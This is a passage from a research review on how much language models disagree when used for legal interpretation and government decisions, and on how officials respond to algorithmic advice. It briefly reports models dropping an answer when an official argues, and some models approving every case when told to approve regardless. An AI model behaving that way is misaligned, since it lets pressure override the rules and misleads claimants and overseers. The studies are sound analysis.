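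Answers varied with the model's family and size and with the format of the question. The models' judgments were at best moderately correlated with people's, and only for some models in some formats. Judges are unlikely to ask whether a model disagrees with the statement that someone is not covered, and a model that gets this wrong may have mishandled the negatives while still interpreting "accessory" the same way. But mishandled negatives do not explain why a model's answer changes when "yes or no" becomes "no or yes".

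A user who wants a particular answer can exploit this sensitivity. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues used two disputes to show how easily small edits to a prompt can change a model's judgment. A judge could sway a model without meaning to, by describing the facts in a way that favours the result the judge expects.

### The lack of a right answer

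In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein distinguish two problems. The "reliability gap" is that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt can change the result. The "epistemic gap" is that even a perfectly repeatable method may measure the wrong thing. They compare the second problem to surveying breakfast-cereal buyers about how hot the surface of the sun is. A large, careful survey would give a repeatable answer, but it would show only what cereal buyers think.

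They also argue that there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning", that is, no independent record of the right answers. In *Snell*, for instance, a researcher could compare ChatGPT's answer with a dictionary, a survey or the trial judge's ruling, but if they differed, the researcher would need a reason to trust one over another. Experiments can therefore measure how much models disagree but cannot establish which one is right.

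Critics object to more than inaccuracy. People accept a judge's ruling partly because the judge has reasoned from the legal sources to a conclusion. A model can write a persuasive opinion without that reasoning, so these critics do not accept persuasive writing as evidence of sound interpretation.

### Contracts with a hidden term

Arbel and Hoffman responded by building a test with right answers. They took a real contract, hid one clause and invented a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes. The hidden clause provides a suitable right answer because the parties had negotiated and signed it, and contract law generally aims to give parties what they intended.

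One contract concerned a musician's concert. In the invented dispute, the musician cancelled after slipping and getting hurt, and the booking agency still wanted its commission. Under the hidden clause, the agency would get its commission even if the show did not happen, unless the agency's own gross negligence was the cause. Readers could have inferred much of this from another clause, under which a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission.

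Across three contracts, 465 members of the public picked the right outcome 55 percent of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges did so 59 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. Six models, each run 20 times, averaged 88 percent. The choice of model still mattered, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 percent and GLM 5.1 scored 70 percent.

The same six models averaged 87 percent on a larger set of 119 commercial contracts, with individual scores from 84 to 92 percent. Companies filed 112 of these contracts after Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had finished training, so those two models could not have memorised them.

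All six models gave the right answer on 87 of the 119 contracts and the same wrong answer on two. On the other 30, about a quarter of the total, the answer depended on the model.

Any two of the models disagreed less often than that. If each is wrong on a share *p* of contracts and their errors have a correlation of *r*, exactly one of them is wrong on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Here *p* is about 0.126 and *r* averaged 0.54, which gives about 10 percent. Uncorrelated errors would have given 22 percent. The true rate of disagreement is slightly higher than 10 percent because two models can also choose different wrong answers. Each model read each contract only once, so some of the disagreement may arise because the same model can give different answers on different readings.

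The models did much worse when the parties had agreed to something unusual. They were right 94 percent of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual commercial or legal rule, and 60 percent when it reversed that rule. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and in each of them the hidden clause reversed the usual rule. One of these clauses let a licensee pass its rights to any third party without asking the owner. Arbel and Hoffman treat this analysis as suggestive because they had a model decide which clauses were unusual, and experts might disagree with some of its choices.

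A reader can predict a hidden clause from what such contracts usually say and from clues elsewhere in the contract. Both lead to the same answer in an ordinary deal, but in an unusual one the general pattern leads to the wrong answer unless the clues are strong enough to overcome it. To separate the two influences, Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the titles of the three original contracts, and accuracy fell from 88 to 68 percent. They also rewrote the contracts to favour the other party, and accuracy fell to 60 percent. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one-third from each contract's own language.

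Arbel and Hoffman note that 60 percent still beats every group of people they tested. But those people read only the three original contracts, not the rewritten ones or the larger set, so the comparison is weak. One of the originals was a bottle supply agreement that many lawyers got wrong because they assumed a more common arrangement. On that contract the models did better than the lawyers but only about as well as the public. A follow-up question asked what price the supplier could charge. In 84 runs where a model had answered the main question correctly, it always got this one wrong, and in 81 of them it chose the price listed in the contract's first section. People did far better on this question.

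The overall score of 87 percent therefore depends on how many unusual clauses the sample contains. The reported rates imply that about 22 of the 119 clauses were unusual. If half had been unusual, the models would have scored about 77 percent. Disputes that reach a judge may well be harder than the sample, as Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge, because parties tend to settle when the result is predictable.

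The experiment answers the objection about ground truth only when the parties agreed on a term that the contract before the judge does not show. The researchers believe that most live disputes are of this kind or are ones where the parties would have agreed had they considered the point, but they call this a guess. If the parties left a gap because they could not agree, there is no hidden answer to recover. The experiment also provides no right answer for *Snell*, where the question was how ordinary people use a word.

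### What counts as reasonable

Many legal questions depend on a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, instead of a fixed rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* compared how 26 models and 500 people apply standards. The researchers asked for a reasonable number in 25 situations, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take, or how many months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors. They asked each model each question 20 times. About half the people answered the same questions, and the rest gave the number they considered ideal.

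The models' answers often fell within the range of people's answers but clustered more tightly. For example, most models required a landlord to give 24 hours' notice. On some questions the models treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Two officials who consulted different models would therefore often get closer numbers than two who relied on their own judgment. But even a modest difference can decide a case. If a landlord gave 30 hours' notice, the answer would favor the landlord if the model required 24 hours and the tenant if it required 48.

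The models also shared some leanings. They gave answers more favourable to the government and to corporations than people did. Their answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. The researchers describe these findings as suggestive and want more systematic tests. If the pattern holds, a tenant or employee could face the same disadvantage whichever model the official used.

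### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The findings that models are unstable and that they agree can both be right, because the researchers varied different things. Choi changed the question, as did Purushothama and colleagues. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* asked every model the same question, and so did Arbel and Hoffman, apart from small changes such as shuffling the answer options. The first set of experiments is closer to the situation of judges who type their own questions, and the second to that of caseworkers who all use a prompt written by their agency.

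The disputes also differed in difficulty. Choi's five came from heavily contested appeals, though GPT-4.1's answers were still fairly steady on three of them. Most of the 119 contracts contained an ordinary clause that a model could predict from similar deals.

Newer models may also give steadier answers. Purushothama and colleagues' only commercial model was GPT-4, from 2023, and Choi's models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025. Arbel and Hoffman used later models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also note that Choi did not let the models reason before answering. That cannot explain the whole difference, because *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* also told its models to answer without reasoning, and their answers still clustered.

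Arbel and Hoffman argue that critics should compare models with people, who disagree too. In one part of Choi's study, people and models judged everyday questions of meaning, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer, and that three leading models were about as far from it, at 20 to 24 points. But these figures do not show how far the models were from each other. Two models that are each 20 points from the average could agree exactly or be 40 points apart.

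None of these studies ran Choi's 2,000 paraphrases on the 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from another test by Arbel and Hoffman, who asked models about disputes under recently filed contracts. They asked in one session whether the first party should win, and in another whether the second party should. The answers were consistent about 85 percent of the time. In the other 15 percent, the same model supported both parties or neither across the two sessions, though some of these inconsistencies may be ordinary variation between runs.

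## Disagreement in administrative decisions and findings of fact

To decide a benefit claim, a caseworker has to establish what happened, apply fixed rules such as a filing deadline, and judge what the rules leave open, such as whether a claimant had good cause to resign. Models mostly agree when they extract plainly stated facts from a document or compare a number with a limit, but they agree less when they have to choose what matters. There is less evidence on decisions than on facts, because some researchers changed the claimant's story instead of the model.

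### Extracting facts from refugee decisions

In March 2026 Canada changed its refugee law. People who claim protection more than a year after first entering the country no longer have access to the refugee tribunal. An immigration officer assesses their risk instead, usually on paper, so the date of first entry can decide whether a person gets a hearing.

Rehaag (2026) used Qwen3.5 to extract facts from nearly 29,000 published decisions to learn who makes late claims, in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*. Rehaag first compared Qwen3.5's answers with those of the larger Claude Fable 5 on a random sample of 600 decisions. Both models screened out 45 court decisions that did not review a refugee ruling, which left 555.

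| Question | Same answer from both models |
|---|---|
| Did the court case review a refugee ruling? | 200 of 200 |
| Did the claimant win? | 554 of 555 |
| Was the claim based on gender, sexual orientation or identity, both, or other grounds? | 535 of 555 (96%) |
| Did the person claim more than a year after first entry? | 503 of 555 (91%) |

Timing was the hardest question because the models had to infer dates, which published decisions often omit or redact. In 41 of the 52 disagreements, one model classified the claim as on time and the other classified the timing as unclear.

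Late claims are the ones the new law affects, but they are rare, so the 91 percent figure also overstates how well the models agree on them. Claude classified 46 claims as late and Qwen classified 39, with 37 in common. Both models therefore classified as late only 77 percent of the 48 claims that at least one of them did.

Some of the disagreement arose because a model's answers can change from one run to the next. When Qwen processed 585 of the decisions a second time, its answer on timing changed in about 6 percent of them, while Qwen and Claude disagreed 9.4 percent of the time. Consistent differences between the models explain about a third of their disagreement if Claude's answers vary as much as Qwen's, and about two thirds if Claude's never vary.

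Rehaag also read 100 other decisions and judged all but one of Qwen's 293 answers about them to be reasonable readings. In eleven decisions, Rehaag would have answered "unclear" but accepted Qwen's "timely" as defensible. A human check like this can catch bad answers, but it would let two caseworkers keep different answers about the same claimant if both were reasonable.

Caseworkers would probably see less agreement than Rehaag did. Rehaag refined Qwen's instructions on half the sample, and the models read decisions in which a tribunal or court had already set out the facts. A caseworker starts with forms, passport stamps and interview notes, which may contradict each other.

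### Deciding whether a claim is true

Models agree less about whether a statement is true than about what a document records. Jordanov and colleagues asked five models from mid-2026, all with web search, to rate 997 public claims on a five-point scale from true to false. All five models agreed on 37 percent of the claims, and pairs of models gave the same rating on 49 to 76 percent.

Much of this disagreement was about degree. On 40 percent of claims, the highest and lowest ratings were one step apart, such as "true" and "mostly true". But on 109 claims (11 percent), they were at least three steps apart, so one model put the claim on the true side of the scale and another put it on the false side. Some models also rated claims "true" more often than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 60 percent of claims, compared with 32 percent for Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research.

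The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76 percent of answers, so an official who received a confident answer could not assume that another model would agree.

The models could find different web pages when rating these claims, whereas two caseworkers with the same benefits file give their models the same evidence. Each model rated each claim only once, so the figures include some variation in each model's own answers. The models disagreed slightly more on the 62 legal claims than on the rest, but 62 claims are too few to show that law is harder than other subjects.

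### Rules with numerical limits

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models cases governed by explicit rules. In one, a lender must refuse to refinance a mortgage if the applicant's credit score is below 680, and the applicant's score is 672. Across nine such scenarios from lending, emergency medicine and university appeals, kappa between models averaged 0.85 overall and 0.99 among the four more advanced models. This agreement is far higher than on hard appeals or consumer disputes.

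The main experiment, however, tested the effect of emotional stories rather than the choice of model. Chun and Elkins added an emotional story to some prompts and a neutral passage of similar length to others, and the approval rate barely changed. They then tried five immigration scenarios, including ones about a deadline for asylum claims and the time an applicant for citizenship must have spent in the country. The emotional stories raised the rate of favourable decisions by 0.8 percentage points on average. In the asylum scenario, accounts of torture and persecution had no effect.

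These results suggest that a moving letter won't lead a model to ignore a deadline. They do not show how often two models would disagree about an immigration case, because the kappa figures cover only the other nine scenarios. Chun and Elkins also left out immigration rules with many waivers, since a sad story could be legally relevant there. Real deadlines often have such exceptions. As Rehaag points out, the United States excuses late asylum claims in changed or extraordinary circumstances. Two models that agree on the date of a claim could still differ on whether those circumstances exist.

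In a control test in the same study, Chun and Elkins changed the decisive fact in each of the nine scenarios, for example by raising the credit score to 700, so that the correct decision changed too. The models were right 97 to 100 percent of the time in four lending and medical scenarios, but only 44 and 55 percent of the time in two university appeals that depended on whether a student's documents were good enough. Across all the scenarios, DeepSeek V3 was right 95 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 66 percent. These two models must therefore have answered some of the questions differently, although both belong to the group with a kappa of 0.99.

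Even a seemingly clear rule, such as "The student must provide outside verification," requires someone to decide whether a particular document counts. A benefits office that requires proof of a cut in hours would likewise have to decide whether to accept an unsigned letter or a screenshot of a work schedule.

Models that agree on clear rules can also start to disagree if the official pushes for a particular result. When Chun and Elkins added an instruction to approve regardless, the approval rate rose from 34 to 85 percent. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B then approved every case, while Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the rules almost as before.

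### Deciding who needs care

Many benefit rules depend on words that officials have to interpret. In Poland, boards that include physicians and psychologists decide whether a disabled person needs constant or long-term care. The test is whether an impairment prevents the person from meeting their "basic life needs" without help. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) asked 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to apply this test to fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia.

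Like Chun and Elkins, the researchers varied the presentation of each case, moving the person's difficulties to the start of the description or attaching a photograph with a sadder or angrier expression. Neither change significantly affected the experts or the models. Because the researchers pooled the seven models, they report no rate of agreement between individual models.

Physicians and psychologists gave similar ratings of how well the people functioned but disagreed about the benefit. Psychologists, who each judged ten cases, found a need for care in 5.35 of them on average, and physicians in 3.67. In interviews, most psychologists counted emotional, social and communication needs as basic, while most physicians thought mainly of physical tasks such as eating, walking and dressing.

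The models' average was 3.57, close to the physicians', and most models defined basic needs as the physicians did. An applicant who can dress and eat but struggles to communicate may therefore do badly whichever model the official consults. But the choice of model may still matter. The number of favourable decisions varied more across the models' runs (standard deviation 2.68) than among physicians (2.00) or psychologists (2.21). The pooled figures do not separate variation between models from variation between repeated runs of the same model.

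A model's definition also did not reliably predict its decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication among the basic needs, but this did not lead it to find a need for care more often.

### Ranking people for scarce housing

When a city has more homeless households than available homes, officials must decide who comes first as well as who qualifies. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this task with real assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, made in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. Each household had answered a questionnaire on topics including health, past homelessness and where they slept. A points system called the VI-SPDAT turns the answers into an official vulnerability score.

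To keep the data private, the researchers ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, on their own computers. Models rank long lists unreliably, so they showed the models two households at a time. The model chose which household should get transitional housing, which lasts longer and comes with support, and the other would get emergency shelter. The researchers sampled about 40 percent of the possible pairs, or roughly 21,000 comparisons for the single adults.

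They then combined the choices into a ranking. Their method works like a random walk in which each step tends to lead from one household to another that the model chose over it. The households the walk visits most often rank highest, so a household gains more from being chosen over a high-ranked household than over a low-ranked one.

The researchers ran the whole process twice for each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

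| Rankings compared | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first and second run | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first and second run | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Each Llama run and the official score | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| Each DeepSeek run and the official score | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Neither model came close to reproducing its own ranking. The set of answers that best predicted a household's rank was mostly different in each run. Living in a car raised families' rank in one Llama ranking and lowered it in another.

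The researchers did not publish a correlation between Llama's rankings and DeepSeek's. But all six Llama rankings correlated slightly negatively with the official score and all six DeepSeek rankings slightly positively, which suggests that the models differed systematically, as well as giving unstable answers. Random variation alone would not produce Llama's results. If each Llama run had been the official ranking plus random error, a correlation of 0.25 between runs would imply a correlation of about 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with the official score, but the actual correlation was below zero.

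A change in someone's rank matters only if it moves them across the cutoff for housing. In St. Louis, 68 of the 325 single adults received intensive housing help. If the city had given those places to the top 68 people in a model's ranking, someone who fell from 200th to 250th would have lost nothing, but someone who fell from 60th to 80th would have lost their place to someone else. If two rankings from the same model have a correlation of 0.25, only about 22 people would be in the top 68 of both, using a bivariate normal distribution as an approximation. Running the model again would therefore cause about 46 of the 68 people to lose their places. If the places were instead assigned by lottery, two draws would have about 14 winners in common.

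The official score is an imperfect benchmark. Critics argue that it is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs, and caseworkers can depart from it. In pairs of single adults where only one received intensive help, the official score ranked that person higher about 69 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for Llama and about 52 percent for DeepSeek (chance is 50 percent). For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores predicted who received intensive help much better than chance.

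The prompt may explain part of the mismatch. St. Louis gives priority to the most vulnerable households, but the prompt mentioned only need and available resources, so the models had to decide what should count most.

Another experiment by Pokharel and colleagues shows that models can differ over which household should get the better housing. They gave eight other models, most of them larger, ten pairs of households and asked about each pair ten times. In one version, the prompt gave only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again within two years. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the household at higher risk in 94 percent of its decisions, while the other seven models consistently chose the household at lower risk. Two caseworkers using different models could therefore have followed opposite policies even if each model always gave the same answer. An agency could state its policy in the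 prompt, but the experiment did not test whether that would make the models agree.

All these models are now old, and the two that produced the rankings were weak even for their time. A current leading model would probably rank much more consistently. But the choice between helping the neediest and helping those most likely to benefit will remain, because it is a policy question that greater accuracy cannot settle.

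### Sorting public comments

The best comparison of narrow and open questions comes from a study that asked the same models both kinds about the same documents. US agencies invite the public to comment on proposed rules, and officials need to know how many people object and why. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept federal food benefits. For each comment, the model stated whether the writer supported the rule and named the main argument in one or two words. The researchers repeated this with five versions of the prompt. Later they had the models choose from a list of 17 arguments that nutrition experts had drawn up for an earlier study.

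| Model | Correct on support or opposition | Average number of themes | Correct theme with the expert list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 137 | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 162 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 232 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 237 | 63% |

An agency that tested the models only on support and opposition would find them almost equally good and might pick Mistral, which was the worst at identifying themes. Support or opposition is easier to classify because there are only two answers and most writers make their position obvious. Themes are harder because one comment can contain several arguments, and a model has to pick one. For example, a convenience store worker objected that minimum stock levels would make fresh food go to waste. GPT-5.4 labelled this "small store burden", Gemini "inventory waste", and Llama and Mistral "small business impact". All of these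 are fair descriptions, but a regulator who read only the labels might respond to "inventory waste" by relaxing the rules on fresh food and to "small business impact" by exempting small shops.

Najera and colleagues measured how far the models' themes overlapped by dividing the number of labels two lists shared by the number of distinct labels across both. The average was 0.13 for two lists from the same model with different prompts and 0.03 for lists from different models. This measure exaggerates the difference, as the researchers acknowledge, because it compares exact wording, so "food access" and "access to food" would count as two unrelated themes. If each model tends to phrase themes in its own way, two models can find the same arguments and still have almost no labels in common.

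Differences in wording may also inflate another of their results, that the models gave three or four different themes to 78 percent of comments. One of their examples of this deep disagreement is a comment that received labels such as "reduced access", "access exception", "access" and "food access". A regulator would probably file these together.

The expert list largely removed this problem, because every model chose from the same labels. The share of comments on which all four models agreed rose from 1.4 to 30 percent, and the share with three or four different themes fell from 78 to 12 percent. But on 61 percent of comments, the models still disagreed about the theme while agreeing on whether the writer supported the rule. Random variation explains little of this disagreement, since the researchers used each model's most common answer from ten runs.

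Najera and colleagues want to use such disagreements to direct human review, and they argue that the list hid differences of interpretation without resolving them. If a shopkeeper complains about both spoiled food and lower profits, the model has to file the comment under either "perishability" or "cost-benefit argument", and the agency loses sight of the other complaint. Disagreement about whether a comment expressed support or opposition rose slightly, from 6.3 to 8.7 percent of comments. The list may have caused this rise, because each argument on it belonged to one side, so a model that chose a poorly fitting argument also had to label the comment with that argument's side.

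The accuracy scores for themes should also be treated with some caution. The list has separate entries for "nutrition", "health" and the relationship between the two, so a model could choose a reasonable category and still be marked wrong. Also, 475 of the 1,260 comments were near copies of nine campaign letters, so if two models classified one popular letter differently, that could count as dozens of disagreements.

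## Whether a different answer changes the official's decision

Disagreement between models harms a claimant only if it affects the decision. Suppose the caseworker whose model answered no had read the file, concluded that a one-third cut in hours was good cause to resign, and granted the claim. Both warehouse workers would then have received benefits, even though the two models' answers differed.

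Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, use the term algorithmic sensitivity for how much the chance of a favourable decision changes when the official sees a more favourable machine output for the same person. If caseworkers grant 40 percent of disputed claims when they see the favourable answer and 30 percent when they see the unfavourable one, algorithmic sensitivity is 10 percentage points. The effect averaged over all claimants is then

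share of claims on which the models disagree × algorithmic sensitivity on those claims

If the models disagree on 20 percent of claims, and a more favourable answer raises a claimant's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the choice of model changes the overall grant rate by 0.20 × 10 = 2 percentage points. In an office with 1,000 claims, the more favourable answers would produce about 20 more grants. The choice of model makes no difference to 800 of the claimants, but it changes the chance of success by 10 points for each of the other 200.

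The sensitivity figure has to come from disputed claims. Models disagree more often in hard cases, where officials are probably less sure of their own view, so a figure from routine claims could be too low. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If a favourable answer persuades caseworkers to grant 12 of 100 disputed claims but makes suspicious caseworkers refuse 2 others, sensitivity is 10 percentage points, although the answer changed 14 decisions.

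### A field experiment in college admissions

Lee and colleagues measured algorithmic sensitivity in real decisions at a highly selective US university in 2022. Admissions officers don't decide cases for the state, but they too are experienced staff who read files and make consequential decisions. They saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, showing which tenth of the applicants the person fell into when a statistical model ranked everyone by predicted chance of admission.

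The researchers built two such models by the same method. They trained the first on applications from 2020–21 and the second on applications from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. They then tested the models on pairs of 2020–21 applicants left out of the training data, one admitted and one rejected. The first model scored the admitted applicant higher in 86.9 percent of pairs and the second in 87.8 percent. Yet the models gave different scores to 73.2 percent of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it.

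The random draw isolated the effect of the score, which ordinary admissions records could not have done. Universities admit high-scoring applicants more often, but those applicants also tend to have better grades and essays, which would have impressed the officers anyway. Among applicants to whom the first model gave an 8 and the second a 5, officers saw the 8 for about half, chosen at random, and the 5 for the rest, so the two groups should have had equally good grades and essays on average. If officers admitted a larger share of the first group, by more than chance would explain, the displayed score must have caused the difference.

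The design also avoided the ethical problem of deliberately giving some applicants a bad score. Because of model multiplicity, the researchers could vary the score without using a model they knew to be worse.

| Applicants with different scores | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
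| First model scored higher (7,166) | 4.20% | 4.48% | 0.29 (−0.65 to 1.23) |
| Second model scored higher (7,139) | 3.71% | 4.27% | 0.56 (−0.34 to 1.46) |
| All (14,305) | 3.96% | 4.38% | 0.42 (−0.23 to 1.07) |

The confidence intervals, calculated here from the published standard errors, give the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. All three include zero, so chance alone could explain the differences. Multiplying 0.42 points by the 73.2 percent of applicants with different scores gives an average effect of about 0.3 points across all applicants.

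Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. These applicants had only a 4 percent chance of admission, so an increase of 1.07 points would have raised their chances by more than a quarter. The same increase would be small in an office that grants half its claims. The experiment is therefore better evidence that few decisions changed than that the score did not affect an applicant's chances.

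The same caution applies to the strongest applicants, those who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model. Lee and colleagues report an average effect of −0.5 points for this group, but their published admission rates give about +0.5. The discrepancy barely affects the conclusion because the margin of error is about ±2 points. Larger gaps between the two scores also did not produce consistently larger effects.

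The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but treated a 6 and a 7 as nearly the same. The experiment cannot show which. Either would make sense, because the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files to read early, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically.

When a caseworker asks a language model about good cause, the model answers the question the caseworker has to decide, gives reasons and can draft the refusal letter. A caseworker can disregard a score of 6 without explaining why, but may find it harder to dismiss a paragraph that cites the regulation.

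### Scores and recommendations in criminal courts

Evidence from Kentucky suggests that officials respond more to a recommendation than to a score alone. Judges there could already see a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the recommendation did not change, and found that decisions without money bail became 50 percent more common for the low- and moderate-risk group.

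Some of that increase may have come from the predictions, because the new policy also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges already used them in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the other 20 percent, she finds that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

Her explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, because whoever designed it takes some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. By this reasoning, a caseworker would get more protection from a model the agency had approved than from a private ChatGPT account, so decisions could be more sensitive to the approved model's answers.

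In Virginia, judges who sentence people for nonviolent felonies receive a risk score, and a score below a cutoff comes with a recommendation to avoid jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above. These defendants are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences must come mainly from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. A second scoring model that rated the same defendant slightly differently could have moved the defendant across the cutoff and had a similar effect.

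Virginia's judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to avoid incarceration, and appeared to use the scores less over time. A recommendation's effect may also depend on the offence. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. In that study, a recommendation made low-risk offenders 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, but only 6 percent more likely for larceny.

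Other research has found smaller effects. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence on risk scores and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. It gives particular weight to the first randomised trial with real judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the score and its recommendation followed the advice 70 percent of the time, but their error rates about who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. Lee and colleagues describe the same trial as finding little overall effect on judges' decisions.

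The 70 percent figure is weak evidence of influence, because judges may have made many of the same decisions without the advice. But advice can change individual decisions even when its overall effect is small. In Virginia, risk scores left the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders unchanged, because judges became more lenient with low-scoring defendants and harsher with high-scoring ones. A comparison of judges with and without advice can miss such changes. To learn whether a different answer changes a decision, researchers have to compare officials who received different answers about similar people.

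The same judge's response can vary over time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. This fits Albright's explanation, since a judge has most to fear from a visible mistake during a campaign.

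### Automation bias and selective reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, the official follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a caseworker might accept a model's output that hours did not fall even though the payslips show they did. In an omission error, the official fails to act because the system raised no alert. If a model's summary leaves out an exception to a deadline, the caseworker may never look for it.

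People also reject good advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the software and whether people are accountable for the result. Earlier research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) suggests that complex tasks and time pressure may increase it, a concern for a benefits office with a backlog.

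Officials can sometimes detect bad advice. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which staff at a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. That ability may be less useful when two language models disagree about a hard case, because both answers may be well reasoned and free of detectable mistakes.

Algorithmic sensitivity differs from automation bias, which means relying on advice more than the evidence justifies. Measuring automation bias usually requires knowing the right answer, but measuring sensitivity does not. Sensitivity can also be high when officials behave sensibly, since a caseworker who knows that a model is usually right has good reason to follow it.

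An official may also follow advice only when it supports a view they already hold, which is called selective reliance or selective adherence. Suppose a caseworker is inclined to refuse a claim. The caseworker cites the model if it advises refusal and ignores it if it advises a grant. The claimant loses either way, so sensitivity is zero, although the records would show the caseworker often agreeing with the model.

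Selective reliance can still lead officials to treat groups unequally. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges tended to spare young defendants despite their high risk scores, following a long tradition of leniency towards the young. In the courts where the scores had most influence, judges were also more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score. Lee and colleagues cite similar evidence from Kentucky, where judges overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

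Access to several language models makes it easier for officials to rely only on the answers they like. An official who dislikes one model's answer can ask another model, or argue with the first until it changes its answer, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did in Suttle and Lillis's experiment. The official can then cite the preferred answer in support of a decision that it did not influence.

### Experiments with language-model advice

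The clearest evidence that chatbot advice can change caseworkers' answers comes from an experiment with 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for SNAP, the US food benefit, but do not decide the applications. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave each caseworker 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Some caseworkers worked alone. The others saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written these suggestions in advance, making each one either right or wrong. The share of right suggestions varied by caseworker, from 53 to 100 percent.

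| Suggestions | Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.0% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 57.1% |
| Medium quality | 80–93% | 73.2% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 76.3% |

Wrong suggestions reduced caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, where it fell by two thirds. Most caseworkers could have answered these questions better alone, so the result is strong evidence of automation bias.

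The averages also give a rough estimate of how much a suggestion affects a caseworker's answer. Per 100 questions, caseworkers in the high-quality group saw between 23 and 47 more correct suggestions than the low-quality group and gave about 19 more correct answers. If the individual suggestions caused this difference in answers, replacing a wrong suggestion with a right one raised the chance of a correct answer by roughly 40 to 80 percentage points. If caseworkers who decided claims were equally responsive, two models that disagreed on 20 percent of claims would produce an average difference of 8 to 16 points across all claimants. With the 6-point effect from Virginia, the difference would be 1.2 points, and with the estimate from college admissions, less than 0.1.

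AI answers would probably influence caseworkers less in an office than they did in this test. Participants were asked not to use Google or other tools, whereas an office caseworker could check the policy manual. No client would lose benefits because of a wrong answer in the test, and 37 percent of participants failed an attention check, although their accuracy was not significantly lower. Each question also had one correct answer, which a hard case may not have.

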